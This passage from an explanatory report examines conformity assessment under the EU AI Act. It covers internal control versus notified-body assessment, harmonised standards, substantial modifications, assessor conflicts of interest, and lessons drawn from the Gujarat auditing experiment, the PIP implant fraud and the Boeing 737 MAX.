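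- Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which they count as an improvement. But the new model is right only 68% of the time, so it seems to be too sure of itself.
- They assessed two of the questionnaire's six dimensions. For lack of time they left out others that also carried medium risk.
- The test data changed along with the model, so the rise from 54% to 68% is not a like-for-like comparison.

Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the photo collections, which may not match what the people pictured felt. Autischer and colleagues make clear that the exercise was not a legal conformity assessment. Such an assessment would require the Act's own procedure, a quality management system and a formal declaration, among other things.

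### Checks on process and checks on behaviour

Some of the Act's requirements concern what the provider does, such as keeping a risk register. Others concern how the system behaves, such as whether it ranks suitable applicants correctly. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to find out which kind is more common. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 separate statements and removed those that imposed no duty on providers or deployers, which left 87 requirements. Four people with backgrounds in AI sorted these into requirements that directly address a risk specific to AI, duties to run a process, and duties to produce documents. Only a minority fell into the first category.

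The count is a poor measure of importance, because a duty to put contact details in the instructions counts as one requirement, and so can something as large as the quality of the training data. None of the raters took part as a lawyer, and lawyers might have sorted some items differently. Still, the general finding is convincing, and adding Article 17 would make the share of process requirements even larger.

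Checking a firm's processes is useful because no single test can cover every customer, job and country for which employers might use a hiring tool. A test on release day also does not show how the tool will behave after the next update. A firm that regularly looks for bias is more likely to catch problems that no regulator thought of, and its records give an authority evidence to examine if a complaint arrives a year later.

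Process checks have a serious weakness as a deterrent, however, because a firm with a biased tool can write a risk management procedure about as cheaply as a firm with a fair one. A test of behaviour costs the firm with the biased tool more, because that firm has to repair the tool or give up the sale. The Act contains such tests, especially in Articles 9 and 15. But the provider usually chooses the metric and the pass mark, as with the two versions of the hiring tool, so a firm with a weak product can often find a test that it passes.

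### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Harmonised standards could in principle take those choices away from providers. For example, one could require that recall differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. A standards committee would then decide how much unequal treatment of job applicants is tolerable. Critics doubt that a committee should make this decision, and measurement cannot settle how many suitable applicants a firm may wrongly reject.

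Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards committees to leave open which metrics and error rates are acceptable. European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments, AI has too many uses for one threshold, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. The standards will therefore probably tell providers how to select and document a metric, but leave the choice to them and ultimately to the enforcement authorities. This answers the worry about unelected committees making such judgments, but it leaves the decision with the company that wants to sell the product. A provider could also get the presumption of conformity by following the procedure carefully, even if it chose a lenient metric or threshold.

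Critics also object to how the committees work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, about the Commission's oversight of the standard-setting process. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the organisation complained that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

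The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman still called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, which supported the critics' complaint about secrecy.

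The standards bodies have made some effort to involve more people. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, has a Task Group Inclusiveness, whose *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help all interested parties take part. The draft of EN 18286 also suggests that a provider could check risks to fundamental rights by consulting affected people or their representatives, testing in real conditions, asking independent experts, or consulting the public bodies that protect these rights. Rejected applicants might then have some say in what the hiring firm counts as acceptable. But the draft states only that a provider "can" do these things, and its annex on consultation contains guidance rather than requirements.

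If harmonised standards do not address fundamental rights well enough, or do not arrive on time, the law lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which also give providers a presumption of conformity. These specifications would at least come from a public institution that answers to the European Parliament. The Commission would still have to decide how large a gap between groups of applicants is too large, a decision it has so far left to others.

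## How self-assessment and third-party assessment proceed

The AI Act sets few pass marks, so the assessor has to judge whether the provider's tests and thresholds were good enough. For most high-risk systems, the assessor is the provider itself. Article 43 determines which procedure applies, and since the 2026 amendments a provider can identify it by answering up to three questions.

1. Does one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, with the AI requirements added. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
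2. If not, is it a biometric system? Providers of systems with any other listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, must use internal control, and no notified body takes part.
3. If it is biometric, do harmonised standards or common specifications cover the Act's requirements, and has the provider applied them in full? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

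The answer to the third question depends on the standards committees as well as the provider. In late October 2026 the only harmonised standard covered quality management, so no biometric provider could yet have qualified for internal control. If the Commission publishes a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part, according to the text of Article 43 on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

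Under this arrangement, following standards takes the place of outside assessment. But a biometric provider might be able to follow every standard, still choose a lenient threshold, and avoid the only procedure in which an outsider could object to that threshold.

### Internal control

*Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the internal control procedure in only four points. It requires the provider to check its quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether the documentation matches what the provider actually does. The firm that sells the tool for ranking job applicants would go through these checks.

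The firm first compares its written procedures with Article 17. A guide for companies from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists thirteen elements that the procedures must cover. The firm might find that it has a rule for approving new versions of the ranking model but none for reporting serious incidents, which it would then write.

The provider then examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements on matters such as risk, data, oversight and accuracy. AESIA advises providers to run trials and test the system where a requirement calls for it, and to record how they checked. Annex VI only requires them to examine the information in the documentation. A provider that only rereads its old test results could probably claim to have done this.

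Finally, the firm checks that the way it developed the tool and the way it will monitor it after sale match the documentation. If the documentation records that the team removed duplicate CVs from the training data, someone should confirm that they did.

AESIA recommends giving this last task to qualified staff who know the system. Annex VI does not require them to be independent of the people who built it, and in a company of ten the engineer who wrote the ranking model may well also check it.

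The firm then decides whether the tool passes. If it fails, the firm can repair it and check again, and Annex VI doesn't require the firm to report the failure. If it passes, the firm signs the declaration of conformity. The firm doesn't send the documentation to an authority, but must hand it over on request. AESIA says providers need not fear disclosure, because authorities must keep these documents confidential, but a firm whose documentation records a known bias is probably more worried about a fine.

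### Assessment by a notified body

The provider of the shop's emotion-recognition system needs a notified body unless the missing standards become available and it applies them in full. It can choose any notified body whose authorisation covers such systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it then submits one application for its quality management system, listing every AI system developed under it, and another for the technical documentation of the system it wants to sell. In both, the provider declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

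The notified body first assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and sends the provider a decision with reasons. It then examines the technical documentation, and it can go beyond the documents in several ways:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
- It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
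- It can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training), but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets still applies.

If the documentation reported good accuracy overall but gave no separate figure for customers over 70, the group for which the art installation's system did so badly, the notified body could ask for one. If the provider then tested the system on only 20 photographs, the body could run a larger test. It could do this without the parameters, by showing the system new faces and counting the errors. It might need the parameters to look for a hidden response that only a rare input triggers, but it would first have to exhaust its other options. This requirement protects trade secrets but lowers the chance of finding faults that ordinary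 tests miss.

Annex VII does not specify how many records an assessor should sample or how deeply to audit. A draft European standard for assessors, prEN 18285, is meant to help with this. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, describes the draft as covering the phases of an assessment, the evidence for each requirement, and templates for reports.

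If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, possibly with conditions. Otherwise the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining can be expensive, so this rule gives providers a reason to check their data early.

A provider can appeal against a refusal. According to AESIA, it can also apply again, but only after changing the system or the documentation. Changing only the documentation is reasonable if the system was sound but poorly documented, though a provider with a weak system could also try this first because it is easier than fixing the system. AESIA adds that when notified bodies for other products can see that a product will fail, they often do not accept the application until the manufacturer has corrected the initial faults. Counts of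 formal refusals may therefore understate how often assessors find problems.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically, has access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for the audits.

No AI assessments have been completed, so there is no record from which to estimate how long the process takes. AESIA puts the average time from application to approval for medical devices in Spain at 6 to 12 months, or up to 18 months under the newer medical device rules. If assessing the emotion-recognition system took 18 months, its provider would have had to apply by June 2026 to be ready for December 2027. Medical devices may take longer to assess because they need clinical evidence, but AI assessors will be doing this work for the first time, which could slow them down.

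### AI in regulated products

The maker of the medical imaging module goes to its notified body for medical devices, which checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. The body has the same powers over data, tests and the model as under Annex VII. It might ask whether the training scans came from every type of scanner that hospitals will use with the module, and require further tests if they did not.

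The 2026 amendments made this route stricter. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, compared the procedures in all the product laws concerned and found that many did not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. An assessor could therefore approve a product with a learning component without examining how the company would notice if the component got worse. The Commission's proposed amendment added a review of the quality management system, but removed the rules on examining the documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessments would then cover the organisation but not the AI.

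The final text avoids both gaps. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the rules on documentation and testing, and adds periodic audits. For the imaging module the difference may be small, because AESIA describes annual and unannounced audits as already normal for certified medical devices. The maker can also include its AI procedures in its existing quality management system for the device. Notified bodies authorised under product laws can carry out the AI checks under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to these products.

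The rules are less clear for toys and other products whose makers may assess themselves. A manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. AESIA concluded in December 2025 that the option was not yet available for products with high-risk AI, because no such standards existed. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept this condition but added that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component. If the AI standards are still missing in August 2028, the condition and the added provision will conflict. The condition probably still applies, since the legislators kept it, but a toy maker could argue otherwise.

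Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap that the amendments did not close. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in classes that otherwise require one, so the AI in them does not count as high-risk and is exempt from all the Act's requirements. The exemption could cover custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake might kill the patient.

### When the AI Office is responsible

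Article 75(1e), added in 2026, changes who is in charge of some third-party assessments of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

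Suppose a large AI company uses its own general-purpose model to build an emotion-recognition service for shops. If the service needs a third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The company still pays the notified body directly but no longer appoints it, which should make the body less anxious to please the company.

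The change does not bring more systems under outside assessment. If the same company built a hiring tool on its model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would assess it by internal control, as any other provider would. In practice, Article 75(1e) will mostly apply to biometric systems.

### What the provider signs, and how long it lasts

Every route ends with the provider signing a declaration of conformity and applying the CE marking, even when a notified body has issued a certificate. The results for the three example systems differ in other ways, assuming the emotion-recognition system goes to a notified body.

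| | Hiring tool | Emotion-recognition system | Imaging module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Provider | Notified body | Notified body for the device |
| Certificate | None | Up to four years | Up to five years |
| Outside audits after release | None scheduled | Periodic | Periodic |
| Assessor's number beside the CE marking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entry in the AI Act's database | Yes | Yes | No |

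The time limits come from the European Commission's *Article 44*. A provider can have a certificate extended after a reassessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by the body's deadline. The hiring firm's self-assessment has no expiry date, and the firm has to repeat it only if it changes the tool substantially. The firm must still monitor the tool and correct it if it stops complying.

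### Exceptions in emergencies

A market surveillance authority can allow a provider to release a system before the assessment is complete. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, it can do so only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers a specific system in one member state, for a limited period, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay. During a flood, for example, an authority could let an emergency service use new software that ranks incoming calls by urgency.

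Article 46 postpones the procedure only if the authority first concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results protects people from later decisions based on them, but cannot undo an arrest that police have already made. Article 46 does not apply to AI in regulated products, which can use only the exceptions in their own product laws.

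### Changes after the assessment

An assessment covers the system as it was at the time and any changes the provider had planned. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the provider no longer sells the system and only an existing customer uses it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding a feature that scores video interviews would almost certainly count, but correcting a spelling mistake on the results page would not.

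Cases in between are harder. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes both the definition and the recital that explains it, which differ slightly. Under the definition, the change must affect compliance, while the recital covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If the hiring firm replaced its ranking model with a different kind of model and got the same test results, it could argue from the definition that it needed no new assessment. The recital supports the opposite conclusion, but recitals are not binding.

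The hiring firm decides for itself whether a change to its system requires a new assessment. A provider with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is a real check, but it relies on the provider to report the change.

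Providers can also plan changes in advance, which is particularly useful for systems that keep learning. If the hiring firm wanted to retrain its tool every month on recruiters' latest decisions, it could describe in the original documentation which data it will use, what may change and which tests each new version must pass. For example, it could promise to withdraw any version whose recall for applicants with career breaks falls more than five percentage points below that for others. Updates within the plan would not need a new assessment.

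This kind of planning could improve safety, because the firm has to set its limits before it knows the results. But the Act does not limit how broad a plan can be. A firm might write that the model will change "as necessary to improve performance", which covers almost anything. A notified body could reject such a plan, but under internal control it would remain in place until an authority happened to read it.

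Some changes come from outside the provider. If the hiring tool runs on another company's language model and that company replaces the model, applicants' rankings may change even though the provider has done nothing. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so the provider would be wise to test the tool again and consider whether it needs a new assessment. Annex VII requires providers to report relevant changes they become aware of as well as those they intend to make.

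#### When an updated system is still the same system

Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new hospital data in overnight updates over about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

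Ferrario proposes a test under which an updated system is still the same system if it has the same function, must meet the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets them to the same overall degree. By this test, the emergency software has probably become a new system, unless the provider planned the changes beforehand. The test is useful because it covers what a system must do well, which accuracy alone did not show in this case.

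Ferrario's test would be hard to use as a legal rule. Taken literally, it would count an improved system as a new one, which could discourage improvements. An overall score can also stay the same while performance falls for one group of patients and rises for another. Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual aid for auditors, not a validated procedure.

A related problem arises when many versions are in use at once. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the software to twelve healthcare institutions, and local changes could make each copy different. The Act has no explicit test for whether two stand-alone systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. An authority that finds a fault in one hospital's copy may therefore have to argue with the provider about whether the other eleven need correcting. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification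 becomes the provider of the modified system and is responsible for the new assessment.

### The case for self-assessment

The need for frequent updates is arguably a better reason for self-assessment than the shortage of auditors that the European Commission cited in 2021. If the hiring firm discovered that its tool marked down women with career breaks, it could redesign the scoring, reassess the tool and release the new version within weeks. If it needed an outside assessor, and the assessor took as long as those for medical devices do, applicants might face the biased version for another year, or the employers might have to stop using the tool.

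If every high-risk system needed assessment by a notified body, a shortage of assessors would also delay sound and unsound systems alike, and small firms would be the least able to withstand the delay. The Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small companies, but this would not shorten the wait.

Third-party assessment may also weaken a provider's sense of responsibility. The provider is legally responsible under either procedure, but one with a certificate can point to it when something goes wrong, while one that assesses its own system has nobody to share the blame. Managers may also become less careful once an assessor has approved the system. And a notified body has a conflict of interest, since it usually depends on fees from the companies it assesses.

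### The case against it

A provider that assesses its own system profits from a pass. Self-assessment can help a provider that wants to find its faults, as with the art installation, but it does little to stop one that knows of a fault and wants to sell anyway. Only a later inspection would expose such a provider, and the provider may think an inspection is unlikely.

Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control happens only once. Annex VI does not require the periodic audits that Annex VII does, so nobody outside the company regularly checks whether it follows its own procedures. They consider such audits essential for systems that keep learning or whose workings are hard to inspect, because a single examination reveals little about how these systems will behave later. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which approves outside assessors, so they may favour outside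 assessment. However, the article presents their own views rather than their employer's, and their reading of Annex VI is plainly correct.

The division between biometric and other systems is also hard to justify by the harm that mistakes can cause. A camera used to judge whether a shopper is bored may need an outside assessor, while software that helps decide whether someone receives disability benefits does not, even though a mistake could leave that person without an income. The division made some sense when the Commission wanted to start with few outside assessments, but it leaves some of the most consequential systems with the weaker procedure.

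The arguments about speed apply mainly to outside approval before each release, since periodic audits need not delay an update. A provider could assess its own tool and release it immediately, and an outside body could visit every year or two and test whichever version was on sale. This would make a false declaration riskier, though it would not prevent the first release of a bad system.

The Commission could introduce something like this without a full new law. Article 43(6) allows it to extend the notified body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effectiveness of internal control will be difficult to judge, because companies that assess themselves do not have to publish their test results or report the systems that failed.

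## Who the outside assessors are and how reliable their verdicts are

Extending outside assessment to more AI systems would help only if there were enough competent assessors and they were willing to fail the companies that pay them. Many notified bodies are private testing and certification companies that already assess products such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. The AI Act gives them a new kind of product to assess but leaves their business model mostly unchanged.

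### How a company becomes a notified body

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which designates assessors and monitors them afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*. A company that wants to become an assessor applies to the authority of the country where it is established. It must describe the procedures it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it wants to assess, as Blue Note Logic's *Application of a conformity assessment body for notification* explains. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the authority can approve only companies that meet the requirements of Article 31. Approved companies are called "notified bodies" because the authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states of them. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation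 certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

Accreditation means that a national accreditation body has confirmed an assessor's competence against an international standard. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as the preferred way for a notified body to show its competence. For the procedure in Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for companies that certify products, processes or services, because the assessor has to examine the technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues consider it adequate for both tasks. But the standard isn't specific to AI, so the value of accreditation depends largely on how closely the accreditation body examines a company's knowledge of AI.

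The European Commission's *Article 31* currently requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors cannot be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it cannot offer consultancy that might conflict with its independence. A firm that helped the maker of the shop's emotion-recognition system write its risk file therefore could not assess that system. The body must also have enough permanently available staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It can use outside experts, but its own staff must be able to judge their work. Staff with this knowledge are probably hard to hire, because AI developers want them too.

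Under the 2026 amendments, a company that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them could submit one application and go through one assessment for both designations. Existing notified bodies could use this route too. However, the European Parliament and Council made it available only where the product law provides for it, so it may not exist yet for some products. They also confirmed that a body designated under several product laws has to apply only once for its AI designation.

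### Codes that limit what each body may assess

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The new Annex XIV contains 22 codes, which companies must use in their applications:

- Eleven product codes, one for each law that remains in Section A of Annex I.
- Three biometric codes, for remote identification, for sorting people into categories and for emotion recognition.
- Eight technology codes. One is for rule-based and similar systems, five are for machine learning (mostly divided by type of data), one is for generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models, and one is for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

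The assessor of the shop's system would presumably need the code for emotion recognition and the one for images and video. If the provider rebuilt the system on a general-purpose model, the generative AI code would apply, and the provider might have to find another assessor.

The codes should keep an assessment company that only understands text systems from approving a camera system, but they are broad. The same technology code covers software that looks for tumours and software that guesses a shopper's mood, and an assessor who is good at evaluating one may know little about the other.

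Recruitment and credit scoring have no codes because no notified body assesses such systems. If the Commission extended outside assessment to hiring tools, it would also have to add a code, and assessment companies would need time to obtain the designation.

### The interim power of existing bodies

Existing product-safety bodies can check the AI requirements before they have an AI designation, but only if the authority that designated them under the product law also assessed their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31 at that time. One of those parts requires experience with the relevant types of AI, so a body that has only tested mechanical parts should not qualify.

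It is unclear how long this power lasts. A recital of the amending regulation describes it as running for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. On that reading, the power would help manufacturers who want an early assessment but would end six months before anyone is required to have one. The binding article sets no end date. It requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, which could mean that a body that applies in time may continue while it waits for a decision.

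Under the recital's reading, the maker of the medical imaging module could be without its usual assessor when the rules began to apply. This would happen if its notified body applied in January 2028 and the authority took a year to decide.

### How many assessors there are

The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the AI Act and the activities each may carry out, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. In December 2026 the list is probably very short and may be empty, because member states have been slow to put in place the authorities that designate assessors.

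Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, only nine had designated both, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had none of these. France and Germany, two of the largest markets, were still working on legislation.

Some companies have obtained accreditation anyway. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had temporary accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council to assess biometric AI systems. The same council accredited DEKRA, which describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence but does not allow a company to issue certificates under the Act. In June 2026 the Netherlands had only draft legislation on its notifying authorities, so a company established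 there could have held an accreditation certificate without having an authority to submit it to.

In October 2025, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, feared that a shortage of assessors could hinder the AI Act, *Euro Roundup* reported (Taylor, 2025). Legislators then postponed the rules, but Team-NB argued that a one-year extension for products was too short because governments had made little use of almost two years. It expected that designation might begin in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all medical devices with high-risk AI. It also pointed out that assessments take more work without harmonised standards, and it predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline.

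Its members would benefit from easier designation, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But their warning is consistent with the figures on national authorities and with what happened with medical devices. In 2023, legislators extended the transition to the newer medical device rules until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, partly because notified bodies could not finish the work in time.

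A shortage could also weaken deterrence before the rules apply, because a developer that expects legislators to postpone the date again has less reason to pay for safeguards now.

### Why an assessor might be lenient

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The provider pays its notified body and, except for systems that the AI Office supervises, also chooses it. Article 31 forbids most of the obvious ways a notified body could have a stake in the result, but it allows the body to depend on the provider for future work.

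A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a verdict. Suppose a notified body expects to earn €200,000 over four years from the maker of the emotion-recognition system. If it is strict, there is a 30% chance that the maker will move to a more lenient rival, so strictness has an expected cost of €60,000. If it is lenient and an authority later discovers the mistake, it loses €2 million from fines, lawsuits and departing customers. With a 1% chance of discovery, leniency has an expected cost of €20,000 and is more profitable than strictness. With a 5% chance, the expected cost is €100,000 and strictness is more profitable.

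Real assessors also care about doing their work properly, and many would refuse to pass a bad system however much business they lost. Losing one customer makes little difference to a body with thousands. The shortage of assessors may even help for a while, because a body with a long waiting list can easily replace a customer who leaves. However, it will also be tempted to rush its assessments.

The Act makes it somewhat harder to shop for a lenient assessor. A provider cannot apply to several bodies at once, and a body that refuses to approve a quality management system or issue a certificate must inform the others. But a provider can still ask around and go to the most lenient body first.

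### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest matters comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

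| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat fee |
| Re-checks | No systematic ones | Independent staff repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

The experimenters set the flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.

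The ordinary audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, where a plant was safe from punishment.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the reformed one, which is good evidence that the incentives, and not just the auditors' character, caused the false reports.

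The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate figures. So the reform changed how some companies behaved as well as correcting the records, and conformity assessment would also have to change companies' behavior to deter unsafe AI.

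The numbers for notified bodies will probably be different. An auditor in Gujarat measured a chimney's emissions against a fixed limit, so a second team could easily show that a reading was false. Two honest assessors of an AI system could disagree about whether its accuracy is "appropriate", so a lenient one could pass off a favourable verdict as a reasonable difference of opinion. This probably makes the problem worse for AI, but European notified bodies also have accreditation, outside supervision and often a valuable reputation, which may make them more honest than the auditors in the study.

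The experimenters introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the results do not show how well any one of them would work alone. The lower pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. Under the AI Act, an assessor's honest refusal to issue a certificate has a more direct effect, because the provider cannot legally sell the system without one.

### The PIP breast implants

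The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE marking. Its file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which assessed PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), it made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP could therefore remove the evidence before each visit and show the auditors a process that matched the file. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed,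 argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved gel.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so this failure does not show that the auditor was lenient to keep a customer. It shows that even an unbiased auditor can approve a dangerous product if it mainly reviews procedures and visits only when expected.

A dishonest AI provider could do something similar by giving the assessor a safer version of its model and selling customers a cheaper one. Swapping a model file takes less effort than changing the contents of an implant, but it can be easier to detect if the assessor records a digital fingerprint of the approved model and an authority checks a customer's copy against it. This check works less well when the model runs on the provider's own servers and customers see only its output.

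Annex VII gives assessors broader powers than TÜV Rheinland used with PIP. But it does not require unannounced visits, which the EU made a normal part of medical device assessment only after the PIP scandal. The imaging module should therefore be subject to unannounced visits, but the shop's emotion-recognition system may not be.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of airliner before airlines can fly them. It has long delegated much of the detailed work to manufacturers, whose employees check compliance on its behalf. Boeing therefore paid the people who checked many parts of the 737 MAX.

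The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain conditions. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to flight at low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. One faulty sensor could set it off. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by aviation regulators from several countries, found that the US regulator, the FAA, was too little involved to understand MCAS adequately, and that Boeing had not kept all the certification documents up to date as the design changed. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

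In its final report on the 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. The survey covered Boeing's work in general, so it does not prove that pressure caused the mistakes with MCAS.

Delegation to Boeing is closer to internal control than to assessment by a notified body. Internal control is weaker in some ways, because Boeing's employees had a formal role that the FAA supervised, while the engineer who checks the hiring tool may answer only to a manager who wants to sell it. The change to MCAS also shows how an assessment can become outdated before the product is released. A hiring firm could make the same mistake if it finished its risk analysis in March and then gave the ranking model more influence over decisions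 in June.

Airliners became extremely safe during decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so the crashes do not show that delegation usually fails. Even with more time, FAA engineers might also have missed the danger. The public learned about MCAS because aviation accidents are thoroughly investigated, whereas the people harmed by a faulty hiring tool usually don't know it failed.

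### Possible remedies

If an authority assigned assessors at random, providers could not choose a lenient one, but the AI Act does not require this. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission selects the notified body. It could do so at random, but the 2026 amendments do not specify how it should choose.

Random assignment has disadvantages. With 22 codes and few assessors, a draw might have only one candidate. An assessor who already knows a provider's systems can work faster and ask better questions, and competition between assessors may keep prices down. The Commission could reduce these problems by drawing only from assessors with the right codes, and by letting the chosen assessor keep the provider until the provider's certificate expires. The assessor would then have some time to learn about the system, but no reason to please the provider in the hope of being chosen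 again.

If providers paid fees into a common pool, they would no longer pay their assessors directly. The AI Act does not provide for this, and providers pay the assessment body directly even when the Commission selects it. Someone would also have to set the fee. Measuring a chimney's emissions takes roughly the same work at many plants, but one AI system may need ten times as much testing as another. If the fee were too low, assessors would do superficial work, and a flat fee would make small providers with simple systems subsidise large ones. Setting several fee levels by complexity could help, though providers would then argue about which level applied to them.

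The Act goes further in supervising the assessors. National accreditation bodies and notifying authorities monitor them, and the Commission can investigate whether a notified body is competent and still meets the requirements. If the body does not meet them and the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw its designation, according to the European Commission's *Article 37*. These checks mostly concern the body as a whole, and no rule requires anyone to repeat a random sample of its assessments, as the experimenters in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

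Repeated assessments look like the most practical addition. Market surveillance authorities can already test systems on the market, so they could pick some certified systems at random and repeat the most important tests. In the invented example, raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 5% was enough to make strictness profitable, even though the provider still chose and paid the assessor. Assessors might object that a second team would judge the same evidence differently. The authority could avoid much of this dispute by repeating measurements, such as accuracy for customers over 70, and checking whether the first assessor reported them correctly. But it would need skilled staff, and many member states are still deciding which authority will do the work.

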